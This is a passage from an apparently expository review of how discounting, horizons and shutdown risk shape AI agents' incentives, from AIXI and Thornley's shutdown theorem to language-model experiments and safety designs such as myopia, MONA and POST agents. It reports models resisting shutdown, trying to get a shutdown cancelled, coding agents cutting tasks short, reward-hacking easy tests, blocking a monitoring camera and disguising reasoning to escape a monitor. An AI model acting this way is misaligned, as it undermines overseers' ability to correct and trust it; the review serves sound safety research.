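This is the basic model's equation with β × s(x, a) in place of γ. The discount factor now depends on the state and the action, so the agent's choice of action also affects how much weight it gives to future rewards.

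*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) generalizes this further by letting the discount factor also depend on the next state. If the discount factor is zero at every ending, the same formula covers tasks that end and tasks that don't.

### The price of survival

An agent that will probably be shut down soon anyway loses less by taking on extra risk of shutdown. Suppose a perfectly patient agent earns 1 per step and faces a hazard of 0.1, so its expected total reward is 10. It can take a shortcut that brings an extra 0.5 once but adds 10 percentage points to the risk of shutdown before the next step. That extra risk lowers its expected reward by 0.1 × 10 = 1, so it declines. At a background hazard of 0.3, its expected total reward is only 3.3, the extra risk lowers it by 0.33, and the agent takes the shortcut.

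The table compares two agents that each receive a reward of 1 per step and can give up some reward once to permanently remove all risk of shutdown.

| Agent | β | Hazard rate h | γ | Value at present | Value without risk | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient but at risk | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.891 | 9.2 | 100 | 90.8 |
| Impatient but nearly safe | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.891 | 9.2 | 10 | 0.8 |

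The impatient agent and the patient one would make the same choices in the basic model, but they respond differently to an offer of protection from shutdown. The impatient agent places little value on a longer life, while the patient one would give up almost ten times what it expects to earn in its present situation to get it.

### When shutdown becomes attractive

Both agents give up some reward for protection because every further step brings them more. If they lost 1 per step instead, every value in the table would change sign, and the patient agent would give up as much as 90.8 in reward to stop anyone from protecting it.

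In the basic model, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, because it raises the value of every policy equally. When the agent can affect its own survival, a policy that keeps it running longer collects the extra amount more often. Hopper's constant reward for staying upright worked this way.

White describes a simulated taxi that had to pick up a passenger on a small grid and drive to a destination. It lost 1 unit of reward on every step except a successful pick-up or drop-off, and a little more for each turn. In one version, the discount factor was zero whenever the taxi was at the pick-up point with the passenger aboard, so losses after that point didn't count. The taxi picked up the passenger, then kept driving off and returning to the pick-up point indefinitely. Each return lost it 2.6, less than it would have lost by driving to the destination.

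When White applied the zero discount factor only to picking up the passenger, the taxi completed the trip, but it chose its route to the pick-up point without regard to what came next. It made fewer turns before the pick-up and more afterwards, when the penalty for turning was twice as large. Its total reward was −8, compared with −7.7 for the best route. Raising the discount factor at that step from zero to 0.1 was enough to correct the mistake.

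*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* uses the incentive to survive as a training tool. A simulated body gets a lower survival probability whenever it exceeds a limit, such as one on joint torque. In one version of the method, the simulation then continues, and only the rewards from that step onwards lose weight. The paper proves that adding a constant to every reward adds that constant, multiplied by a probability of survival, to what the agent maximises.

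In the paper's main experiment, a simulated human with 90 muscles received a reward of 1 minus its effort at each simulated step. The 1 rewarded it for staying within the limits. If the reward had only penalized effort, the simulated human would have done best to break the limits as early as possible. The method matched an established reference method for realistic walking, and its most realistic gait appeared after 21 million simulated steps, compared with 90 million for the reference method.

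In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that the sign of the rewards can determine whether an agent seeks or avoids shutdown. They studied AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI's probabilities for what it will observe next can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it will observe nothing more and take no more actions. They show that AIXI then behaves as if shutdown were a state that gives zero reward for ever, although its model contains no such reward.

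The first results concern an agent that knows its true environment. If its rewards are never negative, it avoids any action that is certain to end its run, as long as some other action has a value above zero. If all its rewards are negative, it takes a run-ending action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes shutdown from the worst possible outcome to the best, even though the agent's tasks stay the same.

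Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest a safeguard based on this. An agent with only negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They admit that such an agent would also be a risk. For instance, if it could not reach its own off switch, it might do damage so that people would switch it off.

Most agents have both positive and negative rewards, and then the sign of the expected total decides. This is where the length of the horizon comes back in. Suppose an agent will lose 1 on each of the next five steps, counting the current one, and then gain 1 on every later step. The value of continuing is

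(2γ⁵ − 1)/(1 − γ),

which is 1.8 at γ = 0.9 and −1.7 at γ = 0.8. The more patient agent would resist an immediate shutdown, and the less patient one would welcome it.

### Survivors who conclude that they are safe

AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate the risk of shutdown. Martin and colleagues prove that this estimate falls towards zero as AIXI keeps acting, whatever the true risk is. Each time AIXI survives a dangerous step, it shifts some of its belief from the true environment to an otherwise identical one without the danger. Only being shut down would be evidence of the danger, and AIXI can't learn from that.

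The robot in the unfamiliar factory reasoned the same way, but half of the factories were safe, whereas AIXI becomes confident that it is safe even in a dangerous environment. This mistake matters most where the risk per step is small or depends on what the agent does, because few agents survive a large risk for long. An agent that has often risked shutdown and survived would come to believe that the threat isn't real, so the threat would stop influencing its choices.

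AIXI's growing confidence in its survival applies only to the path it takes. Suppose one action is always safe, and the other is to jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience gives it no reason to expect to survive the fall, and it keeps avoiding the edge. No computer could run AIXI, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently.

### Agents that stop when a budget runs out

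Some agents cause their own shutdown by losing too much. A trading program stops when it runs out of capital, and a user closes a chat after too many bad answers. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models such an agent as having a budget. Every reward adds to the budget, every loss reduces it, and the agent stops permanently if the budget reaches zero.

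An action's value then consists of a limited-liability term and a survival term. The limited-liability term is the immediate reward, with any loss capped at the remaining budget because the agent won't be there to bear the rest. The survival term is the value of the future, which the agent gets only if its budget stays above zero. Limited liability makes gambles with rare, terrible losses more attractive, but the risk of losing that future makes them less so.

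In an example from the paper, an AI assistant can ask the user for more detail, give a moderate answer, or give an extreme one that goes into great depth. A satisfied user is worth 10, a neutral one 1, a dissatisfied one −20, and a very dissatisfied one −100.

| Action | Possible results | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | neutral for certain | 1 | 1 |
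| Moderate answer | 90% satisfied, 10% dissatisfied | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 95% satisfied, 5% very dissatisfied | 4.5 | 9 |

The last column applies when the assistant has a budget of 10 and one answer left to give. It would now lose exactly 10 if either answer turned out badly. The moderate answer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 to the assistant, and the extreme answer is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9. So it gives the extreme answer, even though the moderate one is better on average for the user, who would bear the other 90 of the extreme answer's possible loss. The assistant would make the same choice at any budget below 50.

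Survival matters more when more rounds remain. In another of the paper's examples, the agent starts with a budget of 1 and chooses in each round between a safe coin that always pays 1 and a risky coin that wins or loses 10 with equal probability. If there are three rounds, starting with the risky coin gives an expected final budget of 6.88, compared with 6.5 for starting with the safe coin. If there are ten rounds, the agent should start with the safe coin, because if it lost the first flip, it would also lose the income from nine later rounds.

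Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. An agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest average reward and can ignore the risk of running out. With a small budget and little time left, it picks the action with the best possible outcome, however bad the worst one. With a small budget and a long future, it picks the action most likely to keep it running, even if another would earn more. An assistant in that position asks for more detail and builds up the user's satisfaction slowly. This may require a very long horizon. In the policies the researchers calculated for the assistant, the risky answer disappears only as the horizon grows from 100 to 200 rounds.

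Much the same pattern appeared in a problem with ten randomly generated actions. With little time left, agents with small budgets gained from their limited liability. Over long horizons, the same agents earned less than they could have without the threat of stopping, because they had to avoid risk. All these calculations assume that the agent knows every probability and makes no mistakes.

The researchers also gave the coin game to five language models to see whether they reason in this way. All five started with the safe coin in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, when the prompt allowed as much computation as necessary, the three reasoning models (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) started with the risky coin, and the other two, which lacked extended reasoning, started with the safe one. When the prompt asked for a fast, intuitive answer, the reasoning models also chose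 the safe coin.

The researchers do not present this as statistical evidence, and the models' written reasoning is another reason for caution. In the three-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly capped a bankrupt player's loss at its budget. In the ten-round game, it counted the full loss of 10, a mistake that would have led it to choose the safe coin in the three-round game too. Its two answers fit the theory, but the longer horizon may not be what changed its choice.

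Increasing the penalty for very dissatisfied users has no effect, because an assistant with a budget of 10 loses only 10 whether the reward is −100 or −1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding a safe alternative instead. In the example, adding a little more than 8 to the reward for a neutral user makes the assistant ask for more detail. This works because asking and the extreme answer have no possible results in common, so the bonus cannot make the extreme answer more attractive too. If the assistant couldn't ask for more detail, the designer could steer it towards the moderate answer only by giving it a positive reward for a dissatisfied user.

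Another remedy is to lengthen the agent's horizon until the survival term outweighs limited liability. The extra time needed is roughly proportional to the value of the agent's future divided by the difference in survival probability between the safe and the risky action. If the safe action is only slightly safer, the agent needs a much longer horizon to choose it.

### Paying to influence a shutdown button

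A longer horizon also gives the agent more reason to interfere with people who want to switch it off. Thornley (2024) makes this precise in *The shutdown problem* for agents that know about a shutdown button and could influence whether people press it.

His example is an agent whose goal is to discover facts. Suppose it is patient enough to prefer 101 facts at step 2 to 50 facts at step 1, whatever happens afterwards.

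1. It then prefers a run with no facts at step 1, 101 at step 2 and shutdown at step 3 to a run with 50 facts, then none, then shutdown.
2. It doesn't care whether shutdown comes right after the 50 facts or one empty step later.
3. So it prefers no facts, then 101, then shutdown, to 50 facts followed at once by shutdown.

The agent would therefore give up 50 facts at step 1 if this kept the button unpressed at step 2. With a discount factor γ, the 101 later facts are worth 101γ now, so the agent accepts this trade if γ is above about 0.495. It would give up to 90 facts at γ = 0.9 and up to 30 at γ = 0.3.

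Thornley's Third Theorem extends the argument to a wide class of agents. The agent must prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them, and its preferences must be transitive and not depend on which other options are available. It must also care only about how much it achieves at each step and when shutdown comes. For every case in which such an agent would give up earlier achievement for later achievement, it would also give up earlier achievement either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one. The theorem doesn't determine which, much as the direction in Martin and colleagues' result depends on the sign of the rewards.

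The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it would accept. Thornley calls an agent perfectly patient if it doesn't mind in what order its achievements come, and such an agent would accept the largest loss. He mentions using impatient agents as one possible way to keep the button under human control. But patience also makes an agent useful, since an agent without any considers only its next action.

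The theorem describes how much an agent would be willing to give up to interfere with its shutdown button. Whether it does interfere also depends on how much it would have to give up and whether it can find a way. A patient agent might therefore leave a well-protected button alone, while an impatient one might block a button that it could disable with almost no sacrifice.

### Does patience make agents seek power?

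Thornley starts from an agent with given preferences. Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), instead compare the best policies for a wide range of reward functions. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how much reward an agent could get from there, averaged over many goals it might have.

Suppose an agent can enter either a shutdown state, where it stays forever, or a junction, from which it moves on to one of two other permanent states. Each of the four states has a reward drawn at random from the same distribution, so shutdown no longer has a reward of zero as in the earlier models. If γ is close to 1, the agent enters the junction unless shutdown has a higher reward than both of the other permanent states, so it avoids shutdown for two thirds of the reward functions. At γ = 0, it compares only the rewards of the junction and shutdown, so it avoids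 shutdown for half of them.

Turner and colleagues prove the general result for agents that maximise their long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. These agents tend to avoid shutdown because it leads to no other state. Turner and colleagues also prove that power changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1.

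Some of the results also hold for impatient agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) analyzes a small environment in which, at any discount factor, most ways of assigning rewards make shutdown no more likely to be the best choice than the alternatives. This is consistent with the example above, where an agent with γ = 0 is equally likely to enter or avoid shutdown.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that the discount factor affects which kind of power an action brings. Impatient agents might gather power that is useful soon, while patient ones might gather power that lasts. An agent with a short horizon could therefore still seize whatever helps it in the next few steps.

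None of this proves that patient agents would harm people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to gather resources at the expense of others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* points out that Turner and colleagues say little about how avoiding shutdown would lead to human disempowerment. The theorems also count reward functions; they don't estimate how likely training is to produce an agent with any one of them.

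### Easier to switch off, but more careless

For the agent that manages the servers, resistance to shutdown and disregard for later harm can move in opposite directions. Suppose it earns a reward of 1 per step and gets two separate offers. In the first, it can give up some reward to remove all risk of shutdown for good. In the second, it can delete the backups, which gains it 10 now but loses it 1 at every later step while it runs.

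| β | Hazard rate h | γ | Most it would pay to remove the risk of shutdown | Value of deleting the backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.941 | 83.2 | −5.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.855 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.891 | 90.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.495 | 98.0 | 9.0 |

With the hazard fixed at 0.05, making the agent less patient reduces what it would give up to avoid shutdown from 83.2 to 0.1. Over the same range, deleting the backups goes from a bad choice for the agent to a very good one. A short horizon can therefore make an agent resist shutdown less but also give less weight to later harm.

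With β fixed at 0.99, a higher hazard shortens the agent's horizon as much as a lower β would, but it gives the agent more reason both to delete the backups and to prevent its own shutdown. At a hazard of 0.5, the agent would delete the backups almost as readily as the very impatient agent, and it would give up about a thousand times as much for a way to prevent its shutdown.

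## How do language models behave when they expect an ending?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict text that people have written, and usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The discount factor γ in this second stage could in principle affect how far ahead the model plans, but developers nearly always set it to 1. The finished model contains no γ that news of a shutdown could change.

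### Discounting in language-model training

In this kind of training, the state is the text so far, each action is the next token, and the episode ends when the model writes an end-of-answer token. Often the model gets a single reward at that point, such as 1 for a correct solution to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, nearly all training frameworks use γ = 1, and researchers rarely try other values. Every answer ends, so the sum of rewards is finite without discounting.

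With γ = 1, a correct answer is worth 1 whether it takes 200 tokens or 20,000. With γ = 0.9999, the short answer would be worth 0.98 and the long one 0.14. The model would then have the same incentive as if it had a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of being cut off and getting no reward for the unfinished answer.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for this training, has no discounting in its usual form. It generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average, without estimating the value of intermediate states. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) contrasts this lack of discounting with PPO, which typically uses a γ below 1, such as 0.99. When the researchers applied GRPO to classic control tasks, a γ of 0.99 often gave the best results.

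There are exceptions, most of which use γ to shorten answers. *Learning When to Think* (2026) lists several recent methods of this kind, one of which multiplies the reward by γ once for every token of reasoning. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained four models with and without a discount. On average, the discounted models were as accurate and gave shorter answers. The researchers tried several values of γ and reported only settings that matched the undiscounted model's accuracy in training, so the result shows that a discount can preserve accuracy, but not that every discount will.

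*GEM* (2025) applies the discount to turns instead of tokens. A small model had to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it learned whether the number was larger or smaller. With lower values of γ, it used fewer turns, approaching the average of about 5.6 that an optimal search needs. *GROW* (2026), which trains agents to act in a simulated world, also discounts the success signal across the steps that led to it.

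In all these cases, the discount shapes the model's habits during training and is not used afterwards. If an operator tells the trained model that it will be shut down in ten minutes, the model's weights don't change. The announcement is input text, and it can change the model's behaviour only through what training has taught the model to do with such text.

Some of that probably comes from human writing, which is full of people hurrying to meet deadlines. Some may come from length limits in training. The survey describes one method that gives no reward to answers over a maximum length and lowers the maximum each round. Another method puts a target length in the prompt and trains the model to keep to it. The first could teach a model to expect an ending, while the second teaches it to respond to one stated in the prompt.

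A model can also work out a plan in its written reasoning if the prompt gives it a goal and the probability of an ending. But its behavior need not follow the discount curves in the earlier sections. Two models both trained with γ = 1 could respond to the same announcement in opposite ways, and something close to this happened in one set of experiments.

### A game that may end after any round

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) had models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each match had a fixed 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, with a limit of 30 rounds.

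Before each move, the model received a prompt with the rules, the probability that the match would end, and the history of moves against its current opponent. The prompt also included instructions for the model to maximise its total score and explain its reasoning before choosing.

Each tournament had five phases and began with 24 players: two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Every player played every other player. Strategies with above-average scores then tended to gain copies for the next phase, while weak ones lost them. Over seven tournaments, the models made almost 32,000 moves and wrote a rationale for each.

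Suppose a player that maximises its score faces Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player defects once and then defects for the rest of the match. The player's first defection brings 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. In every later round it gets at most 1 point instead of 3, a loss of 2. Like deleting the server backups, defecting brings a quick gain and a lasting cost, so by the same rule the player should defect only if its survival probability is below 1/2.

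The three stated chances of ending, 10, 25 and 75 per cent, correspond to survival probabilities of 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. Ignoring the 30-round limit, cooperating with Grim Trigger at a 25 per cent chance of ending earns 12 points on average, and defecting earns 8. At 75 per cent, cooperating earns 4 and defecting about 5.3. So a player that faced only Grim Trigger should cooperate at 10 and 25 per cent and defect at 75.

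The table shows how often the models cooperated in the five tournaments that differ only in which models played and the chance of an ending. The older pair is Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the newer pair is Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

| Models | Stated chance that the match ends after each round | Google's Gemini cooperated | OpenAI's model cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% |
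| Older pair | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% |
| Newer pair | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| Newer pair | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| Newer pair | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini cooperated less as the chance of an ending rose, and almost never when it was 75 per cent. OpenAI's newer model cooperated about equally often when the chance was 10 or 25 per cent, but it was more forgiving at 25 per cent. After exploiting an opponent that had cooperated, it returned to cooperation 33 per cent of the time at the lower chance and 56 per cent at the higher. After an opponent had exploited it, it did so 16 and 19 per cent of the time, respectively. When the chance of an ending was 75 per cent, it cooperated most of all and had died out by the third phase, while Gemini multiplied.

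Payne and Alloui-Cros treat Gemini as strategic and OpenAI's model as naive. That seems right when each round has a 75 per cent chance of being the last. It is less clear between 10 and 25 per cent, since steady cooperation is still the better reply to Grim Trigger at both values. Gemini's drop in cooperation over that range might be sensible against opponents that don't punish defection, or it might be an overreaction to the higher chance of an ending.

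Two other language models classified a random tenth of the players' rationales by whether they mentioned how long the match might last, and agreed on 84 per cent. At a 25 per cent chance of ending, Gemini cooperated in about 63 per cent of the moves whose rationale mentioned this, compared with 82 per cent of the others. In one rationale, it cited the 25 per cent chance as a reason to put short-term points first. At 75 per cent, 146 of Gemini's 148 classified rationales mentioned the match's possible length, compared with only 3 of the 10 from OpenAI's model. In one of its rationales, OpenAI's model mentioned the 75 per cent chance but still cooperated, because this might "foster trust" if the game went on.

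This is suggestive, but a rationale that mentions the horizon may not have caused the move that follows it, and ten rationales are very few. A bigger problem is that Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so nobody can say how much the cooperation rates would vary by chance. The mix of opponents also changed during a tournament as some strategies spread, and it changed differently at different probabilities of ending. These changes can't explain the fall from 77 to 2 per cent, because when the probability of ending was 75 per cent, Gemini defected even after rounds in which both players had cooperated. They could explain part of the smaller differences.

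All these models are also old by 2026 standards, and the experiment measured cooperation. A model that defects sooner in a game for points when the future is short shows one kind of short-sightedness, but it may not hurry or cause damage in other work.

### When the context window seems nearly full

Evidence of haste comes from coding agents, language models that write and run programs over many steps. In practice, the context window limits their horizon. This is the total amount of text a model can refer to at once, including its own output. When the window is full, the session has to stop unless software shortens or replaces the earlier text.

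Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes how Anthropic's new model behaved in the company's coding agent, Devin. As the model approached the limit of its context window, it summarised its progress and became quicker to settle on a fix and close the task. It sometimes took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete because it seemed to treat the window as nearly full, even when plenty of room remained. It consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and its wrong estimates were very precise. Cognition calls this "context anxiety".

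Instructions at the start of the prompt were not enough to stop it, so Cognition repeated them at the end. Using a version of the model with a million-token window but capping its use at 200,000 tokens worked better, and the model then behaved normally.

This workaround raised the apparent limit while the agent still had no more than 200,000 tokens to use. Models also become less accurate as their context fills up, which might by itself have explained the poor work late in a session, but that loss of accuracy depends on the amount of text, which a larger nominal window doesn't reduce. The expectation of an ending therefore seems to have caused at least some of the shortcuts. However, Cognition gives no counts and describes what its engineers noticed while building a product, so it is unknown how large a part the expectation played.

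Anthropic confirmed this behaviour in an account of building software for long coding sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Replacing earlier text with a summary didn't solve the problem, because the same session continued. Anthropic's engineers had to clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent with a file describing the state of the work and the next steps. The behaviour had largely disappeared in a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the engineers stopped using resets.

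Sonnet 4.5's expectation of an ending came from both what it was told and how it was trained. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the model receives its total number of tokens at the start of a conversation and an update on how many remain after each tool use. Anthropic also trained it to use this information and to persist with a task until the end. If Cognition's observations are right, the training didn't fully succeed, and the model sometimes stopped earlier than it would have had reason to without a token count.

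The behaviour has become rarer since then but hasn't disappeared. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide to a model from 2026, warns that in very long sessions the model occasionally suggests a new session, offers to hand over its work, or cuts the work short. This usually happens when the model can see a countdown of its remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown where possible, and otherwise telling the model that it has plenty of room left.

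Some users want a countdown because it lets the model pace itself. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a setting that tells a model roughly how many tokens it may spend on a task. If the budget is clearly too small, for example 20,000 tokens for several hours of programming, the model may decline the task, attempt a much smaller version or stop with a partial result. If a user's software subtracts the same tokens twice, the countdown falls too fast and the model finishes earlier than its real budget requires.

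A language model that declines a task because it couldn't finish it resembles the agent from earlier sections that doesn't build a tool when too few steps remain. The user goes without some useful work, but nothing is damaged. A model that takes a shortcut to finish in time is closer to the agent that accepts a later loss for an immediate gain, since somebody may have to repair the code afterwards. So a nearby ending seems able to prompt both inaction and haste in language models too, although the evidence comes from different models and settings.

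A full context window is only partly comparable to a shutdown, because another session can usually continue the work. Cognition found that Sonnet 4.5 wrote more notes for later use as its window filled, though the notes were often poor and left out important details. An agent with a goal that outlasts it would have reason to write such notes, but so would a model that had only learned to keep notes in long tasks. Neither Cognition nor Anthropic reports that a model took an irreversible action because it expected its session to end. Anthropic says that a model sometimes overruns its budget to complete an action when stopping halfway would cause more disruption.

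### Models that learn of a shutdown

Other researchers have told models directly that a shutdown was coming and observed whether they resisted. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) reviews two of these experiments and asks how much they prove. Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave fictional emails to Claude 4, which could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. The model tried to get the shutdown cancelled.

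Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and, partway through, told each model that its next request for a problem would trigger its shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the prompt also told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when it was instructed that shutdown took priority over everything else.

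Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. But he gives four reasons for thinking these results are weak evidence of whether future systems would resist shutdown when their actions threatened a catastrophe.

1. The task involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe.
2. It was a single study of a single task.
3. The problem lay largely with one model out of thirteen, Grok 4.
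4. Clearer instructions can weaken the effect.

His third reason holds only for the runs in which the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown. Without that instruction, the three most capable models resisted nearly every time. The other reasons are stronger, especially the last. Thorstad reports that when Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, told three leading models exactly how to comply with the shutdown, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down because a more capable system would replace it.

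That reason could have been expected to make the models less compliant, since the argument from expected replacement predicts that a model with a lasting goal of its own will object to a successor. Their compliance is weak evidence that they had no such goal, or at least that it had no influence here. The evidence is weak because a model has very little to gain by staying on for a maths exercise, and because a clear instruction may be enough to make a model comply whatever else it would prefer.

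These experiments measure whether models resist shutdown, not whether they rush when they expect it. If a model deleted some files to finish its task before an expected shutdown, then stopped when told to, it would count as fully compliant. A model might also keep answering maths problems after a shutdown notice only because its first instruction was to finish them, with no change in how far ahead it plans.

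### The missing experiment

None of these studies both varies the stated chance of shutdown and measures irreversible actions. Payne and Alloui-Cros come fairly close, since they varied the chance of an ending, and a defection against Grim Trigger can't be undone. But the models didn't know which strategy they faced, and the paper discusses Gemini's results against Grim Trigger only for the tournaments with a 10 per cent chance of ending. Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave five models a coin game in which a bad flip could end the run for good, but the researchers varied the number of rounds, which the models knew, rather than a risk of shutdown.

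A direct test could ask a model to free disk space on simulated servers like those in the earlier examples. The model could delete the backups immediately, or first spend several steps checking whether anyone still needed them. The prompts would be identical except for the stated chance of shutdown at each step, which might be 0, 1, 10 or 50 per cent. Researchers would run each version many times and record how often the model deleted the backups without checking.

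Based on the small models of waiting, results at the highest risk would be the most informative. At that risk, a language model that acted like an agent whose reward ends at shutdown might do nothing. One that acted like an agent with a lasting goal would still delete the backups if the expected benefit outweighed the expected harm. A model might also ignore the stated risk, as OpenAI's model nearly did between 10 and 25 per cent.

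The experiment should give the model no way to influence the shutdown, so that haste isn't confused with resistance. The real length of the session should stay the same in every version, as it roughly did in Cognition's workaround, so that any difference comes from the expectation alone. Because clear instructions made so much difference in the shutdown experiments, half of the prompts should tell the model never to delete anything before checking. If the model obeyed at every stated risk of shutdown, operators could prevent this kind of haste with one sentence in the prompt. If it obeyed at 1 per cent but not at 50 per cent, they would need a safeguard outside the model, such as a delay before any deletion takes effect.

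## Can a short horizon be used as a safety measure?

When made less patient, the server agent would give up almost nothing to avoid shutdown. Some researchers have proposed going further, to agents that give later steps no weight. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) calls a goal myopic when γ = 0. An agent with such a goal gains nothing from a tool that would help at the next step, money it could spend later, or its own survival, so it has no reason to pursue any of them.

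### A sealed room and a far-sighted overseer

Few useful tasks fit into one step, so a practical design needs a longer horizon. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) sets the horizon at the end of an episode. Its theoretical agent works in a sealed room with a human operator who rewards it, and it maximises only the current episode's reward. Opening the door ends the episode. The agent can influence the outside world only through what the operator carries out of the room, and by then the episode is over, so power over the outside world could not increase the reward it maximises.

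The room removes a motive for the agent to cause harm outside, but it gives the agent no reason to avoid causing it. If the operator leaves with bad advice, the resulting damage also comes after the last step that counts toward the agent's total reward.

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to fill this gap with human foresight. In Hudson's summary, the AI myopically optimises a human's prediction of value. Suppose the server agent gains 10 by deleting the backups, and its overseer expects the deletion to lose 19 later. The overseer gives the deletion an approval score of −19, so its immediate value to the agent is −9, and the agent keeps the backups without looking ahead. Building the tool loses the agent 10 now, but an approval score of 19 makes it worthwhile.

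The agent never gets credit for a later payoff that the overseer didn't foresee, which matters when cheating takes several steps. MONA prevented such cheating in three experiments, none of which involved a shutdown. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, which earned a reward if it passed. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass. With MONA, the reward for the first step depended only on the overseer's opinion of the tests, and the model did not learn to write easy ones. The other two experiments used a loan-review task, in which a model could pass coded hints about applicants from one step to the next, and a grid world where the agent could block a camera that monitored it.

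### What myopia costs

Without an overseer, the agent with γ = 0 is the extreme case of the earlier tables. It never builds the tool, and it deletes the backups for any gain above zero. An overseer can correct this only to the extent that they can predict the effects of the agent's actions, so the agent gets no approval for a good plan that no human understands and no penalty for a slow harm that no human foresees.

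Far-sighted scores can also bring back the incentive to avoid shutdown that myopia removed. Hudson considers an agent whose reward at each step equals the long-run value of its action under some original goal. Even with γ = 0, this agent acts as a far-sighted agent would, including by protecting itself from shutdown, because the reward already includes the benefit of surviving. In MONA, this would happen only if the overseer approved of the self-protection or failed to recognise it. Hudson's method uses the AI's own predictions instead of a human's, so it needs another step to prevent this.

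For example, a robot's direct route to a target crosses a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button on a detour disables these requests. Going straight and refusing any request is worth 10 to the robot, pressing the button first is worth 9, and going straight and accepting requests is worth 5. Hudson first lets the robot refuse requests without penalty, so it has no reason to take the detour. The robot's reward for each route is then what that route would be worth if it refused, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Going straight and accepting now gets 10 plus the bonus, more than any alternative.

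Hudson reports that this worked in small grid worlds where standard training produced agents that avoided shutdown. Changing only the prompt greatly reduced how often language models disguised their reasoning to escape a monitor that could have them shut down. The method still relies on blocking requests having at least a small downside for the robot, since it otherwise gives the robot no reason not to block them.

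All these designs specify what training rewards, but they don't determine what the agent learns. Some of the agents that Krueger and colleagues trained on one-day episodes still gave up reward to benefit the next day's agent. If a supposedly myopic agent acquired a lasting goal, its short episodes would make it more dangerous, because it would expect to lose control soon, and in the model of waiting with a lasting goal, an agent that expects this acts without checking.

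A shutdown timer is a compromise in which the agent's goal covers a fixed period, after which the agent prefers to be off. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, think this would help but doubt that any period is both long enough for the agent to be capable and short enough to be safe. A timer also creates a known deadline, so there is a last step at which the agent can take quick gains without losing anything later.

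### No preference about when shutdown comes

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes instead that the agent may look far ahead, but its choices should not respond to its chance of shutdown. Thornley's earlier theorem, under which patient agents make sacrifices to influence a shutdown button, assumed that an agent either prefers one of any two prospects or is exactly indifferent between them. The new proposal drops that assumption.

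A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown. Thornley wants agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). For example, the agent prefers making ten paperclips in five steps to making eight in five steps, but it has no preference between either of these and any six-step trajectory, however many paperclips it would make in those six steps. Having no preference here means that the agent picks at random.

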